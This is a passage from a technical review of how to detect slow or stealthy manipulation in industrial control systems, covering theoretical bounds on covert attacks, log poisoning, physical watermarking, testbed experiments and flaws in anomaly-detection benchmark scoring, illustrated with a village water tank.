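The simpler course is to keep a fixed reference and accept some drift from it. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) compares the present average with the average from a chosen earlier period, and tests whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice. For the tank, the reference could be the month after a technician last calibrated both gauges, and the threshold could be 20 cm, a fifth of the margin below the rim. Seasonal variation of a few centimetres would then cause no alarm. A gauge drifting by 1 cm a day would reach the threshold after 20 days, and even if the test took another week or two to detect the drift, the village would have more than two months to replace the gauge.

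## Theoretical limits on detecting an adversary who adapts

The classical estimate of CUSUM's detection delay is log(γ)/D, where γ is the false-alarm interval and D is the evidence in each reading. The estimate assumes the fault stays the same as γ grows. This is reasonable for a worn bearing, whose rate of wear doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, but an adversary who knows the detector can adapt. If the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the adversary can make a smaller change, which lowers D. Because D then falls as γ rises, the delay can grow much faster than log(γ).

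Mathematicians have worked out how much an adversary can gain this way against a monitor on a running plant. Related theorems cover the case where an engineer checks stored records before fitting a controller to them.

### Delay in proportion to the false-alarm interval

Ramtin and colleagues analysed this kind of adversary with the exact CUSUM formulas for a continuous stream of residuals. They call an adversary covert if the average detection delay grows in proportion to γ, the average time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm. In one of their examples, the delay is 56 per cent of γ however large γ becomes. A detector that raises a false alarm every 30 days would take 17 days on average to react, and one that raises a false alarm once a year would take almost seven months. The share can approach 100 per cent but not exceed it, because false alarms continue during the manipulation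 and one eventually sounds.

Real monitors take separate readings, so the CUSUM total rises in steps and usually overshoots the threshold slightly. The exact formulas then no longer apply. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that under certain conditions the average overshoot approaches zero as the change shrinks, and the delay behaves as it does for a continuous stream. They verify the conditions for normally distributed readings whose mean or spread changes, and for exponentially distributed readings. A version of the logarithmic rule holds only if the evidence the change produces in one false-alarm interval grows without limit as γ grows. If that evidence settles at a fixed level, the delay is a fixed share of γ, and if it shrinks to zero, the delay is almost the whole interval.

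An alarm with a delay that long is no more useful than a random reminder to inspect the plant. A technician who checked the gauges every 30 days would do better than an alarm with a 30-day false-alarm interval, because the next check would come, on average, only 15 days after a fault that began at a random time.

A smaller change takes longer to detect but does less harm per day. Ramtin and colleagues multiply the size of the change by the detection delay to get the total damage before the alarm. The largest possible total grows as the square root of γ, the interval between false alarms, so making that interval four times as long doubles the maximum damage.

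Suppose the village tank's gauge falsely shows a steady level while slightly more water flows in than out. The monitor compares the gauge with the flow meters once a minute, and the difference normally has a standard deviation of 10 litres. The middle column of the table gives the delay before the alarm sounds for a fixed surplus of 10 litres a minute, or one standard deviation. The last column, calculated from the same formulas, gives the most that any constant surplus can raise the true level, on average, before the alarm sounds.

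| Average time between false alarms | Delay for a fixed surplus of 10 litres a minute | Worst-case rise in the true level before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11 minutes | 3 cm |
| 1 week | 15 minutes | 8 cm |
| 30 days | 18 minutes | 16 cm |
| 1 year | 23 minutes | 56 cm |
| 3 years | 25 minutes | 96 cm |

Raising the threshold to cut false alarms from one a day to one a year uses up more than half of the metre between the setpoint and the rim (last column), and at one false alarm every three years almost nothing is left. An operator who looked only at the middle column would still set the threshold high, because going from one false alarm a day to one a year adds only 12 minutes of delay and avoids 364 nuisance alarms a year.

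These figures overstate the detector's performance because they assume independent readings, flow meters with no constant error, and a CUSUM tuned to the exact surplus, which nobody would know in advance. They also cover only changes that stay constant once they begin, so a varying manipulation might do more than they indicate. Finally, they stop at the first alarm, but the water may keep rising after that if an operator who is used to nuisance alarms presses reset and carries on.

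The square root applies when harm is proportional to the size of the change. Ramtin and colleagues also allow for other relationships, and their result implies that the worst total harm grows more slowly with γ if harm rises more than proportionally with the size of the change. Pipes that tolerate slightly acidic water but corrode quickly in strong acid would fit this case.

Where small errors add up, the operator has a reason to accept more frequent alarms and to make each one less work to check. Staff can tolerate a daily alarm if it triggers an automatic comparison with a second gauge, but not if it sends a technician up a ladder.

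### How far a plant can move unnoticed

Another detector might do better than CUSUM, but *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) derives a limit that holds for every detector. The adversary in the paper knows the plant's model and the statistics of its noise, and replaces the commands on their way to the actuators. The controller estimates the plant's state with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a model with noisy readings.

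Stealth can be measured by a number ε, which is roughly the evidence that each reading provides against the adversary. If a detector must catch the manipulation with some fixed probability, its probability of a false alarm can shrink no faster than about e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings. At ε = 0.01, a detector needs about 460 readings to reduce that probability to 1 per cent. At ε = 0.0001, it needs about 46,000, or roughly a month of readings at one a minute.

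The harm in their theorem is the extra error in the filter's predictions of the sensor readings. They square the errors and express them in units of each sensor's normal residual variance. For a plant with N measured outputs,

extra error ≤ N(d − 1), where d ≥ 1 solves d − log d = 1 + 2ε/N.

With one output, the limit is 0.21 at ε = 0.01 and 0.02 at ε = 0.0001. A manipulation that is a hundred times harder to detect can therefore achieve at most about a tenth as much. With four outputs and ε = 0.01, the total is about twice as large as with one, but the average per sensor is half as large. The limit is in units of normal variance, so a plant with noisy instruments can move further in litres or degrees before anyone could tell.

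At ε = 0, no detector can do better than guessing and the limit is zero, so the manipulation cannot make the predictions any worse than they already were. Bai and Gupta made the same point in earlier work, observing that an adversary who does not care about detection can do arbitrary damage, and that the need to stay hidden is what restricts it.

For some plants the bound is exact, so no other analysis of the same readings could tighten it. But the theorem requires a linear plant, and it excludes plants in which certain commands can change the internal state without affecting any sensor reading. Adding a better-placed sensor would presumably fix this. The theorem also bounds prediction error, which is only indirectly related to damage such as burst pipes or spoiled product.

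Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, consider false sensor readings instead of false commands, and an adversary who prevents the detector from ever sounding. They compare CUSUM with the chi-squared detector, which combines the residuals of all sensors into one score at each moment, compares it with a fixed limit α, and keeps no memory of earlier scores. Their CUSUM adds up the same scores after subtracting a fixed allowance b from each. In the long run, the part of the filter's estimation error that comes from the manipulation stays below

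√α × K / (1 − r) with the chi-squared detector, and √b × K / (1 − r) with CUSUM.

Here K reflects the noise and how strongly the filter reacts to new readings. The factor r, which must be below 1, measures how much of a disturbance remains one step later. The bound is tight for a room that loses heat quickly, where r is low, and much looser for a well-insulated cold store, where r is close to 1. If the plant is unstable without its controller, the hidden error can grow without limit, and the controller can't correct it because it acts on the false readings.

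The village tank falls just outside the bound because r is exactly 1. Extra water neither drains away by itself nor multiplies, so the errors add up.

For equal false-alarm rates, the CUSUM bound is smaller than the chi-squared bound by a factor of √(α/b). Murguia and Ruths say the advantage is "at least two times" for two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1. The factor was 1.28 in their simulation of a chemical reactor with a heat exchanger and three sensors, which allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of readings. At one reading a minute, that would mean 29 false alarms a day. At a more practical rate of one in 43,200 readings, the formula gives an advantage of up to 3.3 for two sensors, so CUSUM's memory of past readings helps more as false alarms become rarer.

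Several assumptions favour the adversary. Murguia and Ruths assume it can read and alter every sensor and, for CUSUM, that it also knows the detector's running total when the manipulation begins. The detector does not send that total over the network, and an outsider could reconstruct it only from the full history of readings. Murguia and Ruths regard the difficulty of learning the total as a built-in advantage of CUSUM over detectors without memory.

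An absence of alarms can also be a clue. If a detector normally raises 29 false alarms a day, four hours without one would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. With one false alarm a month, even a three-month silence happens by chance about one time in 20, so the operator learns little from it. This is another drawback of a high threshold. Bai and colleagues' limit still holds when the operator uses such clues, because it applies to any test of the readings, including a test for too few alarms.

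### When the records themselves may be false

All these monitors compare the plant with a model or a known pattern of normal behaviour. An engineer who builds a controller directly from a log may have neither, only the log itself. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) proves that altered records can be enough to make the resulting controller destabilise the plant. As a precaution, the engineer could test the log before using it.

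Shinohara and colleagues proved that no such test can certify a log as clean if any of it was in unprotected storage, because an honest log from one plant can match a false log from another. For example, two villages with identical tanks might log the same pump commands and water levels, but the second village's pressure gauge reads 10 per cent higher at every depth. If somebody alters the second village's stored pressure readings to match the first's, the two logs become identical, so any test that rejects the false log also rejects the honest one.

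Extra gauges can expose one with falsified readings only if the engineer already has a model that gives the pressure at each depth. Without that model, even knowing that the adversary altered only one sensor's records does not help. Further assumptions can make detection possible again. For example, Shinohara and colleagues mention having a long enough stretch of the log that is known to be unaltered.

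The theorem implies that the unprotected records are useless for any guarantee that must hold in the worst case, because an attacker could falsify them to make the full log consistent with any plant that fits the protected records. A designer who wants the best worst-case performance can therefore ignore them. This is a cautious standard, and an engineer who thinks tampering is unlikely may reasonably use all the data.

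The other consequence is that no controller designed from the log alone can be guaranteed to keep a quantity within its safety limit if the records of that quantity were unprotected. The real plant may never cross the limit, but the log is also consistent with plants that would. Shinohara and colleagues advise keeping the records of every quantity with a hard safety limit in protected storage. For the tank, this means protecting the level record first.

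### Rebuilding the log from protected data

The proposed remedy, Secure DeePC, is a version of the log-based controller DeePC. At first it uses only the protected records and enforces limits only on the quantities they contain. Meanwhile, it adds a tiny random signal to each command so that the live data soon become varied enough to learn from.

The controller then uses what it has learned to rebuild the unprotected records and compares the stored version with the rebuilt one. From then on, it works from the rebuilt log and enforces all the limits. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the live readings supply trustworthy information that the log lacked.

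The method guarantees that, after a finite time, the controller performs as well as a predictive controller with a perfect model. This guarantee requires a linear plant without noise, unfalsified live readings and a protected record of past commands. The protected sensors must also provide enough information to determine the plant's whole state, and the controller must always be able to find commands that satisfy its limits. Shinohara and colleagues leave to future work noisy plants and adversaries who falsify both old and live data.

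The method also requires the plant to behave as it did when the log was made. If scale has built up in the inlet pipe since then, the rebuilt records could differ from the stored ones even though nobody tampered with the log. The method would then report natural drift as poisoning, and an engineer would have to find out which it was.

Shinohara and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart has to balance. The log held 120 readings, taken over 12 seconds, of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle. Only the speed records were unprotected. An ordinary DeePC controller using the poisoned log lost control in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected records followed its targets but broke the speed limit around the 5th and 15th seconds. Secure DeePC broke the limit slightly at the start, before it had rebuilt the log,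 and stayed within it afterwards.

In a chemical plant, even a small early violation could be serious, so an independent safety system would have to cover the start-up period. The experiment, which used a simulated pendulum, confirms that the algorithm performs as proved when the assumptions hold, but it provides no evidence about how the algorithm would perform in a water works, on pumps with noisy sensors.

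### Worst cases and ordinary plants

These theorems assume that the adversary knows the plant's exact model and either the noise statistics or the false-alarm setting. In the poisoning case, the adversary also knows the full state of the plant and everything in storage. A disgruntled engineer might know nearly that much about a small plant. An adversary who knows less will usually make mistakes that leave more evidence, but the theorems don't quantify how much more, or how often anyone attempts such an attack.

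These limits also apply only to particular sources of information. Ramtin and colleagues' detector monitors one stream of residuals, and the test for a poisoned log uses only the log itself. Neither analysis includes a second gauge on a separate cable, a paper record or a laboratory sample, any of which can expose a manipulation that the original data could not.

A change too small to detect may also be too small to matter. If a falsified thermometer keeps an office a twentieth of a degree too warm, the extra heat escapes through the walls and the error never builds up. A detector could miss it for a year, and the heating bill would be only slightly higher. In tanks and corroding pipes, however, the effects of small errors accumulate. The defender can limit the total without improving the detector by regularly taking a separate measurement. Someone who lowers a measuring stick into the village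 tank once a month will find the extra water, regardless of the gauge reading or the alarm threshold.

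## Testbed experiments on hidden changes to a physical process

The theoretical bounds on undetected deviation require knowing the plant's equations and the statistics of its noise. On real equipment, valves stick, acid mixes unevenly and probe readings lag behind changes in the water, so engineers have to find the limit by experiment. This approach dates to 2016, when Urbina and colleagues proposed a way to score a detector against an adversary it never catches. They applied it to a water-treatment testbed, recorded traffic from a working water facility, and a simulated power grid.

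Their best detector kept a tank from overflowing but raised about eight false alarms a day. It also delayed dangerous acidity by a few minutes, but with far more false alarms than any plant would accept. Later experiments add a second method, in which the defender disturbs the plant slightly and checks that the sensors register the disturbance. This quickly exposes recorded or invented readings but does little to detect a gauge that slowly drifts.

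### Scoring a detector that never sounds

Researchers usually judge a detector by its hit rate, the share of manipulations it catches, and Urbina and colleagues began that way. On the testbed's acidity stage, they compared a memoryless test, which checks one residual at a time, with a test that accumulates residuals. Both detected a false acidity reading. Only the accumulating test detected a pump that kept running after the PLC had commanded it to stop. It also easily detected the random manipulations they tried.

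This did little to reassure them, because it is very easy to invent manipulations that a detector will catch. Against an adversary who adapts to the detector, the hit rate is zero for every detector at every setting, so it can't be used to compare detectors.

The damage still differs between detectors, because a stricter one leaves a hidden manipulation less room. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot the largest deviation that an undetected manipulation can cause per unit of time against the false-alarm interval, which they estimate from an untouched plant:

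false-alarm interval ≈ length of the normal run ÷ number of alarms during it.

Each threshold gives one point on the curve of damage against time between false alarms. If one detector's curve lies below another's, it allows less damage for the same number of false alarms. The curve uses the time between false alarms instead of a percentage because what a percentage means in practice depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector decides once a second, and about every 17 hours if it decides once a minute.

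The designer can measure another kind of harm instead of deviation per minute, such as spoiled product or accumulated error. Accumulated error is probably better for slow manipulation, since a gauge that drifts by a centimetre a day scores almost nothing on deviation per minute.

### The tank and the acid pump

The testbed fills a room and purifies water in six stages, each with a PLC and a backup. The memoryless test raises an alarm when the size of a residual, |r|, exceeds a threshold τ. The test with memory is a simple form of CUSUM that needs no description of the fault:

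Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ), with an alarm when S exceeds τ.

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the total keeps falling back towards zero until something changes.

In the first stage, the PLC closes a tank's inlet when the gauge reads 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, which leaves a margin for error of 0.3 metres. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected manipulations that lasted 40 minutes on average. The test with memory kept the error within the margin at a threshold that gave one false alarm per 170 minutes. The memoryless test allowed a large spill except at very low thresholds, where false alarms were frequent.

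The model for the tank is a single equation, water in minus water out. Acidity is harder to predict because the acid pump switches on and off and the water responds only after a delay. Urbina and colleagues fitted one linear and two nonlinear models to data from the plant and ran ten undetected manipulations of about four minutes each. No model could prevent damage indefinitely, but the larger nonlinear model delayed it the longest. With that model, a manipulation needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5, where damage begins, compared with less than three minutes with either of the others. The figure for the smaller nonlinear model is hard to reconcile with an example run in which the pH stayed above 5 for four minutes.

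The next table converts the false-alarm intervals in these and their other experiments into alarms per day.

| Experiment | False-alarm intervals covered | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level, at the setting that prevented a spill | 170 minutes | 8 |
| Acidity | About 0.5 to 2 minutes | 720 to 2,880 |
| Recorded signals from the US water facility | Up to about 17 minutes | 86 or more |
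| Simulated grid frequency | Up to about 6 minutes | 240 or more |

Urbina and colleagues consider the tank's alarm rate tolerable, and it probably is for one tank with a second gauge that a computer checks automatically. But if a person handled each alarm and took the 20 to 30 minutes that the industry guideline allows for a safety alarm, one tank would take up three to four hours of that person's day. A hundred such detectors would produce an alarm about every 100 seconds.

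The 170-minute figure is also uncertain because it comes from eight hours of normal running, which would contain about three alarms at that rate. Three alarms are compatible with a true interval of anywhere from one to 13 hours.

The acidity detector raises false alarms too often for use in a working plant. Even at the setting with the fewest false alarms, one would probably occur by chance during the five minutes of the manipulation. The experiment is good evidence that a better model leaves an adversary less room to manipulate the process undetected, but not that a usable alarm would protect the filtration membranes. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a much higher threshold, and the pH would presumably cross 5 sooner.

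### Recorded traffic and a simulated grid

The US facility let the researchers record more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic between a master computer and 106 PLCs. They could not tamper with a working water supply, so they calculated how far an attacker could have shifted the recorded signals over ten minutes without triggering an alarm. The test with memory again allowed less deviation.

The researchers first predicted each signal from its own past. Adding a second, closely correlated signal to the prediction reduced the possible deviation further, provided the adversary controlled only one of the two. They found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs by computer, without asking the facility's engineers which pump fed which tank. This is encouraging for large plants, where working out such relationships by hand would take a long time.

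The experiments on actuator manipulation used a simulation instead of real pumps, because switching pumps on and off rapidly would have damaged them. The simulated controller had to hold a power grid at 60 hertz while demand varied. A model that used the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings reduced the largest undetected error by at least a factor of ten compared with one that used the readings alone. The memoryless test did better only at settings that gave a false alarm every two or three seconds.

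The control rule also affected the outcome, which surprised the researchers. With a purely proportional rule, which responds only to the present error, hidden manipulation of an actuator could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. Adding an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, allowed the controller to bring the frequency back. The temporary swing could still be harmful, since a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can ruin a generator. The integral term gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, and several such controllers working in parallel can make a grid unstable.

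This result bears directly on learned controllers, although Urbina and colleagues did not test any. An engineer can see whether a PID rule contains an integral term, but would have to test a learned policy to find out whether it counteracts a persistent error in the same way.

### Timing the valves

Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Time Constant*, used the same testbed again, this time monitoring how long a valve or pump takes to finish switching, as measured by a nearby sensor. Small differences in manufacture give each device its own timing. In a separate laboratory set-up, five valves of the same model could mostly be told apart after several hundred operations.

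A separate CUSUM tracked the opening and closing times of each device. Over ten hours of live operation, the researchers carried out 521 brief manipulations of seven types. Their detector, which also flagged switches that were incomplete or took too long, caught every case in which a device switched on and off repeatedly. It caught 83 to 97 per cent of cases with falsified readings during a switch, but only 17 per cent of those in which flow meters reported a false constant value. The last figure is low because the detector relies on timing switches, and those cases did not involve one.

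These figures are hit rates, and Ahmed and colleagues assumed that whoever falsified the readings did not know the detector's settings, so these results can't be used to confirm or correct the 2016 estimates of undetected damage. The method also updates each device's profile with new data, which allows for a valve that slows as it wears, but a gradual manipulation could enter the profile in the same way.

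### Adding a known signal

All the tests so far detect manipulation only when the data look wrong. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the adversary controls every sensor and actuator, because the readings can then agree perfectly with the commands while the plant does something else. Similarly, a replay attack is hard to detect because the controller receives genuine recordings of earlier normal operation.

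Physical watermarking, which the engineers Mo and Sinopoli introduced in 2009, addresses this by making each moment of operation slightly different. The controller adds a small random signal e to its ordinary command:

u = K(y) + e.

Only the defender knows e. The monitor includes e in its prediction of the plant's response. Genuine readings contain a trace of e, which is missing from readings that were recorded last week or invented without knowledge of e.

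Suppose the village tank's controller adds a secret watermark to the inflow each minute, an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 litres, less than 1 per cent of the 600 litres that normally pass through. The monitor can predict each minute's change in volume to within about 10 litres. If somebody plays back a recording that matches everything except the watermark, the monitor's residuals will contain the watermark that the recording lacks. With one false alarm per 30 days, the CUSUM formulas for a continuous stream give an average detection delay of about an hour. If the watermark's standard deviation is 1 litre instead of 5, the delay is about 15 hours.

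A stronger watermark therefore gives an earlier alarm, but it also disturbs the plant more. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking*, analyzed this trade-off for linear plants and simulated it on two models, one of them a system of four connected water tanks. They feed both the residual and the known watermark into CUSUM, which gives the same delay at a lower control cost than using the residual alone. Wang (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, describes the watermark as essentially a disturbance to the plant and lists several attempts to improve detection without increasing that disturbance.

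Using the watermark only when it is needed reduces the control cost. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) sets two thresholds on the estimated probability of an attack. The controller starts adding the watermark when the probability passes the lower threshold, and the alarm sounds when it passes the higher one. In simulation, this removed about 99 per cent of the extra control cost and lengthened the average detection delay by about 35 per cent. That looks like a worthwhile trade-off for a process in which harm takes days.

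### Watermarks on real machines

There is less evidence from physical testbeds than from simulations. On the water-treatment testbed, Ahmed and colleagues used a random delay as the watermark. When the level reading required a valve to open or close, the PLC waited for a secret number of seconds, and the delay should have appeared in the readings. A delay of 5 seconds was hard to distinguish from noise, and reliable detection required more than 35 seconds.

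The longest safe delay is the time the tank would take to overflow from its high mark at maximum inflow with no outflow. In the village tank, a pump that ran for 35 seconds too long at 10 litres a second would raise the water level by 3.5 centimetres, which is harmless. A reactor that heats quickly might become dangerous in less than 35 seconds.

In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength from moment to moment. They trained the policy on a computer model of a small motor like those in milling machines and 3D printers, then ran it on the real motor. When a replay began, the system detected it with certainty within five readings.

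The fullest measurements of how detection affects normal operation come from an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. The balanced policy raised an alarm after about one reading on average, while a policy rewarded only for saving energy took 34 readings. A policy rewarded only for detection raised an alarm immediately, but its watermark was about 130 times as strong in normal operation and pushed the machine about 100 times as far off course.

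The study also shows a limit of earlier work on linear plants. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, proved that their method learns the best watermark while the plant runs, provided the plant is linear and does not change. The motor, however, behaves differently at different speeds. When Aftabi and colleagues fitted a single linear model to it, the method settled on a watermark so weak that a replay attack raised almost no alarms. The version designed in advance either disturbed control of the motor too much or was too weak, depending on how much disturbance it was allowed. Aftabi and colleagues ran this comparison on a model of the motor, and they were testing a rival method against their own.

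Two features of the motor experiment limit what it shows about slow change. The replay hid the fact that the motor was moving far from its commanded path, so the discrepancy was large from the start. The threshold also allowed a false alarm on one reading in 200, which would mean about seven false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

A watermark can also be recovered outside a laboratory. In *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025), researchers added a known signal to the braking of a self-driving car on a public-road layout and recovered it from a roadside radar's speed measurements. They used the signal to tell which of two cars was sending the messages, and the test involved no falsification. But the radar was independent of the car, and a plant could use an independent second sensor in the same way.

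### Moving the setpoint

A watermark on the valve command requires access to the controller's output and usually a model of the plant. In *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, Dai, He and colleagues propose changing the setpoint instead, which an operator can already do from the control-room screen. If the setpoint rises slightly, the reading should follow. They show that, for a linear plant under PID control, a small random change in the setpoint has the same effect as a watermark on the command, multiplied by a factor that depends on the controller's weights.

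The experiment used a simulated chemical plant with 41 measured variables. Every hour, the setpoint for the reactor's liquid level moved by a random amount, typically half a percentage point around a target of 65 per cent. A neural network learned normal behaviour from 72 hours of data, then monitored runs in which the level readings were false. The delays below are averages over three manipulations of each type.

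| What happened to the level readings | Average delay, fixed setpoint | Average delay, moving setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller received readings from hours earlier | 5.71 hours | 1.42 hours |
| The controller received invented readings | 2.63 hours | 0.62 hours |
| The readings were blocked | 3.57 hours | 3.68 hours |

Dai and colleagues warn that these delays depend on the alarm threshold, since a detector that flagged every reading would have no delay. A measure that does not depend on the threshold supports the result for replayed readings. The probability that the network scored a manipulated moment higher than a normal one rose from 87 to 98 per cent.

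The process's performance barely declined. Running costs rose from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour, an increase of about $175 a year. Dai and colleagues call this a 2.42 per cent increase, but their figures give about 0.02 per cent. Average production stayed the same, though output varied slightly more.

The gain was smaller when the defender did not know which sensor to check. For this case, Dai and colleagues moved all seven setpoints at once, by smaller amounts, and tried 15 manipulations on different sensors. Detection improved in 11 cases and worsened in four. The average probability of ranking a manipulated moment above a normal one rose from 63 to 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Some setpoints affect safety or product quality, and operators could not move those.

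### Why slow drift passes an active check

The manipulations in the experiments on watermarks and moving setpoints replaced or blocked the true readings. A watermark check can miss a slow error that is added to true readings instead. The village's ageing gauge reads a centimetre lower each day, but its reading still rises when more water flows in and falls when less does. The watermark therefore still shows in the readings, and the check passes while the water in the tank slowly rises towards the rim. A gauge that lost sensitivity would eventually fail the check, because its response would be too small.

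Dai and colleagues prove that, in a linear plant, a sensor can pass their two statistical tests only if the average power of its distortion is zero. But the proof assumes an infinite sequence of readings and doesn't limit how long detection can take. A very slow drift adds so little distortion to each reading that the tests might not detect it in time to protect the tank.

A controller that had learned from poisoned data would also pass an active check, because its sensors and valves work normally. The check shows only that the readings are live, so an operator still needs a second gauge to tell whether they are accurate.

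### Scale, time and learned controllers

Urbina and colleagues compared the three kinds of experiment. Data from a working plant give the most reliable false-alarm rate, but researchers may not tamper with the plant to measure the harm. Simulations allow any manipulation but give unrealistic false alarms. A testbed is partly suitable for measuring both false alarms and harm, but only for manipulations its equipment can survive.

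Scale is one reason the false-alarm figures are weaker. The testbed has 12 PLCs, half of them spares, while the US facility has 106, some with more than a thousand stored values. Even if a detector works on one tank, the facility's engineers still have to decide which signals to monitor and who will respond to the alarms.

The short length of the experiments is a more serious limitation for slow manipulation. The tank's false-alarm rate comes from eight hours of normal running, the valve-timing results from ten hours, and the setpoint results from 72 simulated hours. In eight hours the village's ageing gauge would drift by about 3 millimetres. Such short runs include no change of season, hardly any wear and probably no recalibration, though these are most likely to set off a sensitive detector or force its owner to raise the threshold. The manipulations were also short, lasting about four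 minutes for the acid and 40 minutes for the tank. Nobody can safely extrapolate from these experiments to a change that takes months.

The controllers in these experiments followed fixed rules. The testbed's PLCs switched pumps and valves at set levels, the motor's firmware used fixed weights, and the simulated chemical plant used ordinary PI loops. Only DynaMark had a component that learned by trial and error, and that component set the strength of the watermark and did not control the motor.

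A learned controller could make an active check easier or harder. A controller that keeps learning might benefit from the extra variation, and Secure DeePC already adds a tiny random signal to its commands for that reason. But a policy trained with a constant setpoint may respond erratically when the setpoint moves. The monitor would then raise an alarm about a working sensor.

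## Benchmark studies of machine-learned anomaly detectors

Researchers needed only one equation, water in minus water out, to monitor the first tank of the water-treatment testbed. A whole plant may need hundreds of such relationships, so many researchers use machine learning to infer them from recordings of normal operation. The best of these detectors catch most attacks in public benchmarks, but the benchmarks contain hardly any slow changes, and a widely used scoring rule gives no credit for an early alarm. Engineers also have to update detectors as plants change, and a detector that updates during a manipulation can learn to treat it as normal.

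### How a detector learns what is normal

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a popular design called an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. For the village tank, the input y might be the last ten minutes of level, inflow, outflow and valve position, or 40 numbers in all. An encoder f reduces them to a code z of perhaps 15 numbers, and a decoder g tries to recover the original 40:

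z = f(y), ŷ = g(z), score = ‖y − ŷ‖².

Training adjusts the network until the scores on normal recordings are small. Since the code has no room for 40 separate numbers, the network has to rely on relationships between them, such as the level rising when inflow exceeds outflow. A falsified level breaks that relationship, so the network rebuilds the readings badly and the score goes up. Other detectors are forecasters, which predict the next readings from recent ones and score the error. In both designs the score comes from a residual, and the alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. A common threshold is the score that only 1 per cent of normal readings exceed.

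These networks usually work from only a short stretch of readings. One forecasting network in *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the last 50 seconds, during which the village's ageing gauge would drift by about 0.006 millimetres. The forecast would also be based on readings that were already wrong, so the next wrong reading would be close to it. Adding up the differences between forecasts and readings with CUSUM could give such a detector a longer memory, but only if the network's own errors averaged out to zero over weeks.

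### What the public recordings contain

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) comes from a six-stage water-treatment testbed, WADI from a water-distribution testbed, HAI from a testbed that imitates power generation and storage, and BATADAL from a simulated water network.

| Dataset | Normal operation | Operation with attacks | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
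| SWaT | 7 days | 4 days | 36 |
| WADI | 14 days | 2 days | 14 or 15, depending on the study |
| HAI (2021 version) | About 11 days | About 5 days | 50 |
| BATADAL | 1 year, hourly readings | About 9 months, hourly readings | 14 |

In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 detectors that learn from normal data and found that 63 used the SWaT dataset, 24 used WADI and 6 used HAI.

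Very few of the attacks are slow. Kravchik and Shabtai list ten SWaT attacks that falsify a sensor reading, and in eight of them the reading jumps to a false value. In the other two, a level reading moves by 1 millimetre every second, or 3.6 metres an hour. This is as fast as the fastest overflow in the village tank example and more than 8,000 times as fast as the ageing gauge.

Three of WADI's 15 attacks are deliberately faint, with errors smaller than the ordinary noise, according to *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026). The detector in that paper scored 0.615 out of 1 on WADI and 0.832 on SWaT, and the paper attributes the gap partly to those three attacks. But a small change isn't necessarily slow. The longest attack in SWaT lasts about ten hours, and none of the physical testbeds recorded attacks for more than about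 five days, so their data can't include a manipulation that takes a month. BATADAL covers a long enough period, but its plant is simulated.

### A scoring rule that rewards luck

Researchers usually summarise a detector with an F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack readings that the detector flags:

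F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Many papers apply a rule called point-adjust before scoring a detector. If the detector flags even one reading during an attack, every reading in that attack counts as detected. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the data and find the rest of the attack.

The effect on the score can be very large. If a recording lasts 10,000 minutes and contains one 1,000-minute attack, a detector that flags 1 per cent of minutes at random will flag about 10 minutes of the attack and 90 normal ones.

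| | Ordinary scoring | With point-adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes counted as detected | 10 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Normal minutes flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which random scores also matched the best published results on real benchmarks under point-adjust. A random alarm is more likely to land in a longer attack, so point-adjust inflates detectors' scores most on the long attacks that matter for slow manipulation.

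The rule also does not penalise delay. In the example, F1 would still be 0.96 if the only correct alarm came in the last minute of the attack, after the tank had overflowed. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) criticises point-adjust for both flaws, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) finds that most other scores also handle delay poorly.

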